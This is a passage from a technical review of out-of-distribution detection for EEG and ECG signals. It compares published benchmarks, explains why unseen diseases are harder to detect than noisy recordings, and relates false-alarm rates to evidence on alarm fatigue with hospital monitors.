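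SITN's weakest result was 0.604, on the mildest high-pass filter, probably because that filter removed only a narrow band of frequencies. The six filters, from the 2 Hz high-pass to the 15 Hz low-pass, removed roughly 2%, 6%, 10%, 14%, 41% and 71% of the range from 1 to 50 Hz. SITN's scores rose in the same order: 0.604, 0.749, 0.822, 0.872, 0.986 and 0.990. A flow should turn every part of a familiar signal into noise of about the same strength, so a missing band's effect on the score probably depends on its width, not its medical importance. This is a drawback for EEG, where the slowest waves occupy little of the frequency range but can be a sign of brain injury.

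The benchmark supports Li and colleagues' criticism of classifiers and part of their criticism of generative models. Likelihood became worse at detecting windows resampled to 200 Hz as training data increased, even though more data should produce a better model of EEG.

The evidence is weaker for their broader claim that generative models are unsuitable for OOD detection. SITN used the same flow as the likelihood score and reached 0.989 on those windows. It also outperformed the classifier-based scores when the researchers trained both models on only 125 windows from 25 people. The flow had evidently learned what distinguishes real EEG, but the likelihood was a poor way to extract that information.

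Li and colleagues' point about arbitrary choices still applies to SITN, because its designers chose to test for a bell curve and for repeating patterns. Some kinds of change might affect neither. Three of the five alterations in the benchmark directly changed the signal's frequencies, and these tests may be especially sensitive to such changes.

SITN detected differences between groups of patients much less well than differences in processing. When Bomatter and Gouk trained it on TUAB and tested it on CAUEEG, it barely separated the two collections, with an AUROC below 0.55. When they trained it on CAUEEG and tested it on TUAB, the AUROC was 0.740. Less than 2% of the people in the CAUEEG training data were under 50, yet younger people in TUAB did not get clearly higher scores. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a patient resembles those in the training data, although these scores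 aren't necessarily wrong, since nobody knows how different the EEGs really are.

These AUROCs describe only how well each score detects altered windows. A window can look unfamiliar without causing a wrong diagnosis, and Bomatter and Gouk measured the effect on diagnostic accuracy separately.

### New classes in EEG and other time series

All the alterations in the benchmark are covariate shifts. To study semantic shift, researchers usually withhold a class from training, as Ibrahim and colleagues did with groups of heart diseases.

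In *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs*, Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues (2026) withheld movements from training instead. A brain–computer interface (BCI) turns EEG into commands, for example by recognising which movement a person is imagining. They trained a network for each user on three of four classes and tested whether seven scores could detect the fourth. The table shows the median AUROC on three public datasets with 9, 12 and 62 users. People in the second dataset made the movements rather than imagining them.

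| Score | 9 users | 12 users | 62 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.547 | 0.545 | 0.665 |
| Energy | 0.530 | 0.543 | 0.673 |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 0.547 | 0.528 | 0.625 |
| Distance to class centres | 0.524 | 0.497 | 0.463 |
| Density of features | 0.519 | 0.504 | 0.489 |
| Uncertainty averaged over five networks | 0.542 | 0.580 | 0.686 |
| Uncertainty with parts of the network randomly switched off | 0.597 | 0.737 | 0.679 |

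For many users, the network was more uncertain about familiar movements than about the withheld one. Mulder and colleagues attribute this to the natural variability of EEG, which keeps uncertainty high even for familiar classes. Li and colleagues describe the same confusion in ambiguous photographs.

In the largest dataset, five of the seven scores detected the withheld class better for users whose movements the network classified more accurately, with rank correlations from 0.68 to 0.83. If familiar classes cause little uncertainty, the extra uncertainty from a new class is easier to see. Averaging over several versions of a network may also have helped because each user supplied only 120 to 450 examples per class, too few for the versions to converge in the way that Li and colleagues warn about.

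Detection results also depend on which class is withheld. In the largest dataset, resting and moving both hands were easier to detect than moving one hand, so a detector tested only on the easier classes would look better than it is.

Gungor, Rios and colleagues (2025), in *TS-OOD*, ran a similar test on 13 collections of time series covering a wider range of signals, such as handwriting, gestures and road traffic. They trained networks on half the classes in each collection. Keeping both halves within one collection made the test realistic, because a detector could not succeed merely by noticing a different sensor. They compared eight detection methods and some variants, using three types of network.

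Most of the methods performed poorly, including several that work well on images. One set of comparisons used networks trained to give similar features to a signal and an altered copy of it. Even with the best type of alteration, the AUROC averaged over detection methods was only 0.634. The type of alteration sometimes made a large difference. On a collection of sign-language movements, the average was 0.76 when the alteration stretched the signal's height and 0.61 when it added random noise.

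The most successful approach modelled the features of each known class separately. One version fits a flat surface to each class's features and measures how far a new window's features lie from it. This distance is a linear reconstruction error, so by Bouman and Heskes's proof, features far from every training example get an error of zero if they lie on one of the surfaces. The method did well on these collections because the withheld classes' features mostly lay off the surfaces, but a designer can't count on that for an unknown disease or artefact.

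TS-OOD is only indirect evidence about medical signals. None of its 13 collections consists of ECGs or EEGs, and ten have fewer than 300 training examples before the withheld classes are removed. Neither Gungor and colleagues nor Mulder and colleagues tested a flow-based method, so their results don't show whether SITN would detect a new class as readily as it detects a changed filter.

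## Why is an unseen disease harder to detect than a bad recording?

A loose electrode can disturb every heartbeat in a window, while a serious disease may alter only a short stretch of each beat. Most OOD scores rise with the size of a change in the signal, regardless of its medical importance. This is probably the main reason detectors find unusable recordings much more easily than unfamiliar diseases.

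### Testing the same filters on disease and noise

Ibrahim and colleagues tested five kinds of filter on both problems. For the disease problem, they used PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 ten-second, 12-lead ECGs from 18,869 patients. Up to two cardiologists labelled each ECG, and the labels fall into five groups: normal, heart attack, conduction disturbance, hypertrophy and ST/T change (an altered ST segment or T wave). One ECG can belong to several groups.

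The researchers withheld one disease group at a time. They removed every ECG with that label from the training data, even if it also had a familiar label, and trained the filters on the rest. They then tested the filters on other patients, including some with the withheld disease. A good filter gives patients with the withheld disease higher scores than healthy patients and those with only familiar diseases.

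For signal quality, they used the Brno University of Technology ECG Quality Database (BUT QDB), the three-grade database mentioned earlier. It holds 18 long single-lead recordings of people during their daily activities. In the worst grade, even the QRS complexes are undetectable. They trained the filters on the two better grades and tested whether the filters could detect windows that contained some worst-grade signal.

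Three of the filters use reconstruction error. The first is a plain autoencoder, and the second is a variational autoencoder, which adds randomness to the compressed signal. The third, masked anomaly detection, hides each time step in turn and predicts it from the others. A normalising flow uses likelihood. Deep SVDD (support vector data description) trains a network to place familiar windows close to a fixed point, then measures how far a new window lands from that point.

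The researchers also tried two measures of classifier uncertainty on the disease task. Monte Carlo dropout repeats a prediction with random parts of the classifier switched off, and a deep ensemble compares the predictions of several separately trained classifiers. Both give a high score when the predictions differ. The table shows the AUROC for each withheld disease and for unusable signals.

| Method | Hypertrophy | Conduction disturbance | ST/T change | Heart attack | Unusable signal |
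|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| Masked anomaly detection | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Normalising flow | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.71 | – |
| Deep ensemble | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.69 | – |

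Every filter detected unusable signals far better than it detected any disease. The plain autoencoder almost always scored an unusable window higher than a usable one, but it scored an ECG showing a heart attack higher in only 59% of pairings.

These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers tried many configurations of each method and kept the one that scored best on the test data. Small differences between filters also mean little. Deep SVDD scored higher than masked anomaly detection on heart attacks (0.692 to 0.665) in the group's previous study, *Enhancing ECG Classification Robustness with Lightweight Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Filters*, but lower (0.673 to 0.697) in the new one.

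The comparison between noise and disease is also unfair. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that the two tasks differ in their data, number of leads, preprocessing and definition of an anomaly, so the scores don't prove that noise is inherently easier to detect. The bad signals in BUT QDB were also so bad that nobody could find the QRS complexes in them, whereas a slight abnormality can be enough for a disease label in PTB-XL. Mild recording problems can be just as hard to detect as diseases. In the EEG benchmark, the best detector scored only 0.604 on the mildest high-pass filter.

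The group's rejection experiment adds noise to the PTB-XL recordings but scores noise and disease together. A fairer test would add known amounts of noise and score the two separately.

Low resolution and wrong labels may also have lowered the scores on the disease test. The researchers reduced every ten-second window to 512 time steps, which removes all frequencies above about 26 Hz. This could hide fine notches in a QRS complex, but a filter can detect unrecognisable QRS complexes without that detail. Some of the disease labels must also be wrong. However, by the earlier formula for the highest measurable AUROC, a perfect detector would score as low as 0.74 only if the error rates in the two groups of labels added up to 52%, which is unlikely.

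### How little a disease can change the signal

Suppose a detector uses the mean squared reconstruction error on windows scaled to an average power of 1. Noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB has a tenth of the signal's power, so the error rises by 0.10 if the model reproduces none of the noise.

Now suppose a disease shifts the ST segment of every beat by 0.3, and the ST segments make up a tenth of the window. If the model reproduces none of the shift, the error rises by

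0.1 × 0.3² = 0.009,

which is only an eleventh as much.

A shift of this size can matter to a doctor. If one unit is 0.2 mV, the standard deviation of the beats in the earlier rescaling example, then 0.3 units is 0.06 mV. Doctors treat a lowering of the ST segment by 0.05 mV as a possible sign of poor blood supply to the heart. Even a shift of 0.1 mV would add only 0.025 to the error, a quarter of what the noise adds.

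A threshold low enough to catch the 0.06 mV shift will also flag healthy recordings with mild noise. Noise adds 0.009 to the error when the signal-to-noise ratio is about 20.5 dB, meaning the heart's signal has 111 times the power of the noise. A cardiologist could easily read such a recording.

In practice, the disease may add even less than 0.009. An autoencoder can't store random noise in a few numbers, but a shifted ST segment is smooth and may resemble shapes from the training data, so the model can often reproduce it. *Enhancing ECG Classification Robustness* suggests that autoencoders did poorly on unseen diseases for this reason.

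The same study found an even wider gap for a diffusion model, which adds noise to a recording and then tries to restore it. Its AUROC was 0.96 for unusable signals and 0.52 for heart attacks. The researchers suspect that the added noise was too weak at low frequencies, where most of an ECG's power lies. A slow change such as a shifted ST segment would then remain after the noise was added, and the model would copy it into the restored version.

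### Healthy people differ too

The example so far gives every healthy recording the same error, but healthy hearts differ in size, position and timing, so their errors vary. Suppose the errors on clean, healthy recordings follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The disease raises the error by less than half a standard deviation, and the noise raises it by five standard deviations. If the errors on diseased and noisy recordings have the same spread, the AUROC is about 0.62 for the disease and above 0.999 for the noise.

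A threshold that flags 1% of the clean, healthy recordings would catch 99.6% of the noisy ones but only 3% of those with the disease. Lowering the threshold enough to catch half of the diseased recordings would also flag 33% of the healthy ones. These numbers are hypothetical, but the two AUROCs are close to those the autoencoders achieved on ST/T changes and unusable signals.

The disease can still be visible in the signal. *Outlier Detection in ECG* (Atamny, Saguner et al., 2023) cites a classifier that separated normal from abnormal PTB-XL recordings with an AUROC of 0.96 after training on labelled examples of both. The classifier learned from the labels which differences matter. A filter has no such labels for an unseen disease, so it has to treat a harmless difference between two healthy people much like a dangerous one of the same size.

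### Overlap with familiar diseases

The filters in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment were trained on ECGs from both ill and healthy patients, and different diseases can look alike on an ECG. Hypertrophy and conduction disturbances, for example, often also change the ST segment and T wave. If a designer withholds the ST/T group from training, the training data still contain many altered ST segments, so an unseen ST/T change may resemble them. In a previous study, the same research group proposed this as the main reason ST/T changes and heart attacks were the hardest to detect.

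Atamny and colleagues provide a rough check of the overlap explanation, because they trained their models on healthy ECGs only. With the better of two error formulas, their variational autoencoder distinguished healthy PTB-XL recordings from those with conduction disturbances, heart attacks and ST/T changes with AUROCs of 0.89, 0.80 and 0.81. The corresponding figures for Ibrahim and colleagues' variational autoencoder were 0.65, 0.58 and 0.61. Disease was much easier to detect when the training data contained no disease, as the overlap explanation predicts.

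Hypertrophy doesn't fit this explanation. It was the easiest group to detect for Ibrahim and colleagues' variational autoencoder (0.78) but the hardest for Atamny and colleagues' (0.60). Adding other diseases to the training data shouldn't make hypertrophy easier to detect, so something else must differ between the studies. Atamny and colleagues used raw signals and split the recordings by index number rather than by patient, but neither difference clearly explains the reversal.

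The error formula can matter as much as the training data. On CPSC 2018, a Chinese collection, Atamny and colleagues' variational autoencoder scored 0.83 with the mean absolute error and 0.65 with the mean squared error. Squaring gives more weight to a few large errors, such as those around a tall QRS complex, than to small errors spread along the signal. The best formula therefore depends on the disease, which the designer doesn't know in advance.

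Patients can also have a familiar and an unfamiliar disease at the same time. By Atamny and colleagues' counts, the four disease labels occur 18,260 times in PTB-XL. Only about 12,300 of its ECGs lack the "normal" label, so an abnormal ECG has about 1.5 disease labels on average. If a patient has a known conduction disturbance and an unseen hypertrophy, much of the ECG will match the training data. The classifier may then be confident, and even correct, about the conduction disturbance while missing the hypertrophy.

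### When the classifier's uncertainty works better

The filters were better at detecting hypertrophy and conduction disturbances, but classifier uncertainty was better for ST/T changes and heart attacks. Monte Carlo dropout reached 0.74 on ST/T changes, while no filter exceeded 0.67. An ST/T change is therefore hard to identify only for filters that detect unfamiliar shapes.

Overlap between diseases may help a method based on uncertainty. Some versions of the classifier might classify an unseen ST/T change as a heart attack and others as hypertrophy, and this disagreement produces a high score. But if all versions classify an ECG with unseen hypertrophy as normal, the score would be zero, however unusual the QRS complexes were. Ibrahim and colleagues offer a similar explanation but say that their experiments don't establish it.

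Averaging over diseases hides this reversal. Deep SVDD averages 0.72 over the four groups and Monte Carlo dropout averages 0.71, so the two look interchangeable. Choosing the best method for each disease in hindsight would raise the average to 0.76, but a designer can't do this for a disease nobody has anticipated.

The results differed again for altered EEGs, where a flow-based detector did best and the classifier's confidence was nearly useless. The best family of methods depends on the kind of shift, so success on changed equipment is weak evidence of success on new diseases. Ibrahim and colleagues could not test classifier uncertainty on BUT QDB, because its acceptable recordings form a single class and give a classifier nothing to distinguish.

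### Unfamiliar movements in EEG

In most ECG tests, patients with the unseen disease are different people from those in the training data. Mulder and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested networks on movements withheld from training, because each network's familiar and unfamiliar movements came from the same user and the same equipment.

The networks were still poor at detecting new movements, with a median AUROC of at most 0.74 on any of the three datasets. They were much better at their main task, distinguishing the familiar movements from one another, with average AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.96.

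The difficulty is like that of detecting a small ST shift when healthy hearts also vary. Imagining a movement slightly changes certain rhythms over part of the brain, while the rest of the EEG varies from moment to moment. This variation can make even familiar movements hard to classify with confidence.

Accurate classification didn't guarantee good detection. For some users, the network distinguished familiar movements with an AUROC of about 0.95 but detected the unfamiliar one worse than chance. Mulder and colleagues could not explain these cases, and they recommend measuring detection separately even when a classifier works well. Simplifying the classifier's task by training it on two familiar movements instead of three improved some methods on one dataset but worsened others on another.

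### Why unknown heartbeats looked easy to detect

Yu and colleagues report much better results, with an AUROC of up to 0.97 for detecting unknown heartbeats. They combined the energy score with ReAct (rectified activations), which caps unusually large feature values before the classifier computes its raw scores. The cap is meant to keep the classifier from becoming overconfident when an unfamiliar input produces very large values.

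Two tests used the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, a collection of 48 half-hour recordings from 47 people. The first withheld premature atrial beats and right bundle branch block, and the AUROC was 0.97. The second withheld premature ventricular beats and left bundle branch block, and the AUROC was 0.85. A third test, on the INCART database, withheld only premature atrial beats, and the AUROC was 0.70.

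The impressive first result depends almost entirely on one person. Of the 1,331 unknown beats in the test set, 1,254 were right bundle branch block, and PhysioNet's *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database Directory* shows that all of these came from one recording of a 72-year-old woman. The detector may have responded to something peculiar to her heart or her recording instead of the disease. The recording also contains 314 normal beats, so the researchers could test this by checking whether the detector separates her blocked beats from her normal ones.

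The result is also weak evidence of how well the detector finds premature atrial beats, which made up only 6% of the unknown beats. The AUROC for a mixture of unknown beats is the average of the AUROCs for each type, weighted by the number of beats of that type. A detector that ranked every blocked beat correctly and the premature atrial beats at random would score 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.97, which matches the reported figure. The lower score on INCART, where premature atrial beats were the only unknown type, suggests that they are much harder to detect.

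The second test has similar problems. Its test set had no beats with left bundle branch block, so the 0.85 applies only to premature ventricular beats. Two people supplied about three quarters of those beats, by PhysioNet's counts. By contrast, PTB-XL averages fewer than 1.2 ECGs per patient, so a single person has little influence on Ibrahim and colleagues' results.

Window length also makes the two studies hard to compare. Yu and colleagues scored windows about one heartbeat long. A premature ventricular beat is wide and oddly shaped, so it changes most of such a window. In a ten-second ECG with 12 beats, the same beat would change only about a twelfth of the signal. Atamny and colleagues cite two other detectors of single abnormal beats with AUROCs between 0.93 and 0.96, also well above most results for whole recordings.

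The last difference is how the researchers chose the cap for ReAct. Yu and colleagues tried 20 caps and kept the one that worked best on a test set that included the unknown beats. In the second test, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.54 without ReAct and 0.85 with it, so most of the apparent success came from a cap chosen using the beats the method was supposed to detect. Mulder and colleagues set the cap at the 90th percentile of feature values from familiar EEGs alone. In their tests, ReAct gave no significant improvement for six of the seven scores, including energy, and only a slight one for the seventh.

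## How many false alarms does a small error rate produce?

AUROC compares unfamiliar and familiar windows in one-to-one pairs. In daily use, a wearable may record a thousand familiar windows for every unfamiliar one, so a detector that rarely misjudges a familiar window can still raise far more false alarms than true ones.

### One wearer, one day

A day has 8,640 ten-second windows. Suppose about 9 of them (1 in 1,000) are OOD and the other 8,631 are in-distribution. A detector that catches 95% of OOD windows and has a 1% false positive rate would correctly flag about 8 windows and falsely flag about 86. Only about 9% of its flags would be correct, and the wearer would get a false one every 17 minutes on average, or about 1,200 over 14 days.

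More generally, let π be the share of windows that are OOD, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the false positive rate. Then

share of flags that are right = πs / [πs + (1 − π)f].

The reciprocal of this share is the number of flags someone has to check to find a true one. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* reports this figure for its model as the "number needed to evaluate".

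| False positive rate | False flags a day | True flags a day | Share of flags that are right | Flags to check per true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 432 | 8 | 2% | 54 |
| 1% | 86 | 8 | 9% | 12 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 8 | 49% | 2 |

The bottom row is too optimistic because it leaves out the true flags lost when the designer raises the threshold. If ID and OOD scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a detector that catches 95% of OOD windows at a false positive rate of 1% would catch only 81% at 0.1%, and 45% of its flags would be right. To get 90% of its flags right without missing more OOD windows, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.01%, or one false flag a day.

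With those bell curves, the detector in this example has an AUROC of 0.998. In the EEG benchmark, the best detector reached that level on only one of the 15 alterations to the main dataset. A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false flags, because AUROC doesn't depend on how many windows of each kind there are. If the AUROC is 0.99, a random OOD window outscores 99% of ID windows on average. The other 1% amounts to 86 ID windows a day that look more unfamiliar than the OOD window the detector should find.

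This problem doesn't show up in a test set with equal numbers of OOD and ID windows, where 99% of this detector's flags would be right.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and the true share depends on what the designer counts as OOD. If 8% of a wearer's windows were low quality, roughly the share in SAFER, and the designer counted them all as OOD, 89% of the flags would be right. But the detector would raise about 736 flags a day, which may be too many for anyone to check.

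### Why false flags cluster

Few wearers would get the average of 86 false flags a day. Windows from one person come from the same heart and usually the same device, so their scores are correlated. Someone with a harmless bundle branch block has a wide QRS complex in every beat. If the training data contain few such beats, the detector may flag that person all day and rarely flag anyone else.

If the detector wrongly flags 0.2% of windows from 98 wearers and 40% of windows from two others, who have unusual but harmless signals, the average false positive rate across all 100 is still 1%. But the 98 wearers get about 17 false flags a day each, while the other two get about 3,456 each and together receive 80% of the total.

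No single threshold suits both groups. Suppose each person's scores on ID windows follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and typical wearers have a mean of 0. The threshold is then about 2.9, and the unusual wearers have a mean of about 2.6. The designer would have to raise the threshold to about 4.95 to cut the unusual wearers' false positive rate to 1%. If a typical wearer's OOD windows have a mean score of 4 and the same spread, this change would reduce the share of them that the detector catches from 87% to 17%.

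Clustering also makes it hard to choose the threshold. If the designer calibrates the detector on 20 people drawn at random from this population, there is a 67% chance that none of them has the unusual signal. In that case, a threshold that flags 1% of the group's windows would flag about 62% of the windows from a wearer who has it, and the average false positive rate in use would be 2.2%. The designer needs to record more people, since recording the same 20 for longer wouldn't help.

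Correlation also weakens statistical guarantees, as it does for SITN. In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) calculate an upper bound on the share of silenced alarms that are genuine, and they acknowledge this limitation.

False flags can also cluster in time. If 86 flags are spread evenly over a day, they interrupt someone about every 17 minutes, but 86 in a row make a single episode of about 14 minutes, perhaps caused by one loose electrode. The number of alarms therefore depends on how researchers count them. The cardiac-arrest study counts at most one alarm per eight-hour block, so a patient can have no more than three a day.

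### Alarms from bedside monitors

Hospital bedside monitors are the best-documented case of continuous alarms. They detect events by comparing measurements such as heart rate with set limits and checking for dangerous rhythms. A false alarm means that the event did not happen. Because these monitors don't detect OOD inputs, their alarm rates can't predict how often an OOD detector would raise false flags. But both kinds of system search long recordings for something rare, and artefacts and unusual patients can cause errors in both.

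Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from 461 consecutive patients in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). During March 2013, the monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes at each bed.

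Four nurse scientists then reviewed all 12,671 alarms for six types of abnormal heart rhythm. They looked at seven ECG leads and, if necessary, blood pressure and oxygen signals. When two of them independently rated the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95% (kappa 0.86). Overall, 88.8% of the alarms were false.

| Alarm | Number | Share false |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (chaotic activity in the lower chambers) | 158 | 32% |
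| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a run of fast beats from the lower chambers) | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause (three seconds without a beat) | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (beats from the lower chambers at an ordinary rate) | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (slow beats from the lower chambers) | 1,260 | 97% |

The patients spent 48,173 hours on the monitors, which is about 17.3 million ten-second windows. If each of the 11,251 false alarms counts as one wrongly flagged window, the false positive rate per window was only 0.065%.

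One patient produced 5,725 of the 12,671 reviewed alarms, or 45%. Even if all of those were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too. Of the 502 true ventricular tachycardia alarms, 334 came from one patient, whose implanted device ended each attack. Without those 334 alarms, the share of ventricular tachycardia alarms that were false rises from 87% to 95%.

A second analysis of the same 461 patients, *Double Trouble*, found that 211 had no arrhythmia alarms, 167 had only false ones, 71 had both true and false ones, and 12 had only true ones. So 71 of the 83 patients with true alarms also had false alarms that could distract staff from the true ones.

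Alarm numbers varied just as widely in a Berlin study of 3,205 intensive-care patients, *The influence of patient characteristics on the alarm rate* (Sinno, Shay and colleagues, 2022). The median was 119 non-technical alarms per patient per day, and the range was 1 to 9,438.

### Artefact, unusual patients and unsuitable settings

Drew and colleagues were surprised to find that the signal was too poor to read in only 9% of the false alarms. Artefact probably caused more than 9%, because a recording with a brief burst of movement could still count as readable. They suspected that such bursts caused many false alarms. In one case, six leads appeared to show ventricular tachycardia, probably because the patient was doing something like brushing their teeth, while the seventh showed a normal rhythm.

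Artefact can be a much bigger problem when patients are moving around. *High Incidence of Inappropriate Alarms in Patients with Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillators* examined 2,996 recordings from a Swiss registry of patients who wear a device that can shock the heart out of a dangerous rhythm. Artefacts accounted for 91% of the recordings, and only 3.7% showed a rhythm that the device should detect.

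Other false alarms in San Francisco came from signals that were normal for that patient. The patient with 5,725 alarms had left bundle branch block and very low QRS complexes in the limb leads. Low complexes can make a monitor miss beats and report a pause or asystole (a stopped heart). This patient's chest lead showed complexes tall enough to detect, but the monitor didn't make full use of that lead. Across all patients, at least one lead showed a QRS complex in 91% of false asystole alarms and 94% of false pause alarms.

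The monitors also often mistook the wide beats produced by bundle branch block or a pacemaker for an abnormal rhythm from the lower chambers. These alarms could occur even when the signal was clean, so better electrodes would not have prevented them.

Unsuitable settings caused a third group of unnecessary alarms. One patient with persistent atrial fibrillation had a heart rate of about 130 to 135 beats per minute, just above the default limit of 130. That patient's monitor raised more than 15,000 heart-rate alarms and another 15,000 for the atrial fibrillation, which staff already knew about. It averaged 211 alarms an hour over six days, many of them correct by the monitor's rules but useless.

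In patients with pacemakers, false alarms came partly from the heartbeat and partly from the monitor settings. Nurses had turned on the monitors' pacemaker mode for only a third of these patients. Researchers at GE, which made the monitors, reanalysed the data in *False arrhythmia alarms can be reduced by algorithm improvements* (Kaski, Vanhatalo and colleagues, 2015). They traced 81.3% of false alarms to 24 patients, 20 with pacemakers and four with bundle branch block, and attributed the alarms to settings and patient conditions rather than the algorithm. Drew and colleagues argue that monitors should look for pacemaker signals automatically. By that standard, many of these alarms would be due to a fault in the monitors' design.

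Nurses often left the alarm settings alone or changed them too little. Fidler, Pelter and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units*, looked at the 337 San Francisco patients who had heart-rate alarms. Nurses adjusted the limits for only 51% of them, after a median of 17.9 hours. They typically changed the upper limit by 5 beats per minute and the lower by 1, and alarms did not become less frequent afterwards.

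Part of the reason may be that the monitors are hard to use. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* (Sowan, Staggers and colleagues, 2021) describes a test in which 30 intensive-care nurses were given 40 common tasks on a monitor of the type they used at work. Half of the nurses could not troubleshoot a false ECG alarm, and 11 could not turn off the pacemaker mode.

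### Newer evidence

The San Francisco study covered one hospital and one manufacturer. *VTaC* (Lehman, Moody and colleagues, 2026) is broader, with 5,037 ventricular tachycardia alarms from three US hospitals and three manufacturers. At least two experts reviewed each alarm, and 3,596 alarms (71%) were false.

This rate is lower than the 87% in San Francisco, but the two studies selected and defined alarms differently. Lehman and colleagues took at most five alarms from each patient's record so that no single patient would dominate the result. They also counted a run of five beats as ventricular tachycardia, while the San Francisco study required six. Lehman and colleagues say that their false alarm rate closely reflects the rate in real intensive care units. The limit of five alarms makes this doubtful, because staff hear every alarm from patients who set off hundreds.

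The first two expert reviewers gave different labels to 21% of the 5,742 alarms they examined, even though they could see the full signals. The final collection leaves out 392 of these disputed alarms that remained unresolved, and another 313 alarms that were unreadable or uncertain. It therefore contains fewer of the hardest cases than a hospital would see.

False alarms also weakened the link between alarms and patients' outcomes in a larger San Francisco study, *Ventricular tachycardia and in-hospital mortality in the intensive care unit* (Prasad, Isaksen and colleagues, 2023). Monitors raised at least one ventricular tachycardia alarm in 30.1% of the 5,679 admissions. Experts confirmed the rhythm in only 11.6% of admissions, but they checked only episodes that a newer algorithm had picked out. After adjustment for age, sex and other illnesses, patients with confirmed ventricular tachycardia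 died at 1.39 times the rate of those without it. For patients with a monitor alarm, the ratio was 1.06, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Recent studies still report high numbers of alarms, many of them technical or brief. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) counted 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments over two months. About 86% were technical, such as those for a loose electrode. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* recorded 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan neonatal unit, and 87% of them lasted 30 seconds or less.

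Wearable monitors on hospital wards can produce fewer alarms. A 2026 review, *From perception to response*, describes a system that alerted nurses only if a measurement stayed out of range for at least 14 minutes. The system produced a median of 4.5 alerts per patient per day. But 878 of its 972 alerts were technical, and 94 were about a patient's condition. Reviewers judged 33 of those 94 true, 41 false and 20 unclear.

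### True alarms that need no action

Some correct alarms require no action from staff. *Robust parameter extraction for decision support using multimodal intensive care data* cites a study of 2,942 intensive-care alarms in which 86% were false, 6% were true but clinically irrelevant, and 8% were true and significant. Many studies combine the first two groups as "non-actionable" alarms, so the non-actionable share is not a false alarm rate. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* reports that earlier studies' estimates of this share range from about 72% to 99%.

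The San Francisco study recorded 168 true ventricular tachycardia alarms, excluding those from the patient with the implanted device. Only 12 of these episodes lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, and they occurred in six patients. Waiting 30 seconds before sounding each alarm would have removed 93% of the true alarms but delayed help in all 12 emergencies.

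Some alarms remain in use after the medical reason for them is gone. The most common type in San Francisco, with 854,901 alarms, was for extra beats from the heart's lower chambers. Doctors once treated these beats with drugs to prevent more dangerous rhythms, but a 1989 trial found that patients who received the drugs died more often than those on placebo. Accelerated ventricular rhythm doesn't call for treatment either. *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise* (Hu, 2019) reports that a chart review found no record of any response to true alarms for it, though nurses may have checked on some patients without writing it down.

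OOD flags can be correct but unnecessary in the same way, since an unfamiliar window doesn't always lead to a wrong diagnosis.

### Do staff stop responding?

Alarm fatigue occurs when staff become desensitised to frequent alarms and respond to them slowly, ignore them or switch them off. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in a US hospital in 2010 after several alarms for a low heart rate. No one working on the unit that day remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, reported 98 alarm-related incidents for 2009 to 2012, 80 of them fatal, according to Sinno and colleagues. These figures don't show how often alarm fatigue was the cause, because an alarm-related incident can also involve a wrong setting or a broken device.

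*Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017) reports on a study that filmed care in a children's hospital. According to *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*, from Becker's Hospital Review, there were 11,745 alarms in 551 hours of video, of which 50 needed action. The median response time was 10.4 minutes.

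The nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for lethal rhythms and 10.4 minutes for others, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). They also responded faster if the patient's earlier alarms had needed intervention (5.5 minutes compared with 10.7). The number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours did not affect their response time.

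These results suggest that nurses judge how likely an alarm is to matter, rather than simply tiring during a shift. The results don't rule out gradual desensitisation over months or years. Nurses with at least a year's experience took 8.8 minutes to respond, compared with 4.4 minutes for newer nurses. That difference could reflect desensitisation, but experienced nurses may also be better at recognising which alarms can wait.

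The Swedish study found that staff responded more slowly when there were more alarms, but the size of the effect depended on the type of alarm. The median time to confirm an alarm was 11 seconds for the most severe alarms and 132 seconds for less severe ones. It took 128 extra alarms an hour to add one second to the median for the most severe alarms, but only about five for less severe ones. Busy hours bring more work as well as more alarms, so the alarms may not have caused the delay. In interviews, though, some staff said that repeated false alarms led them to assume the next one was false too.

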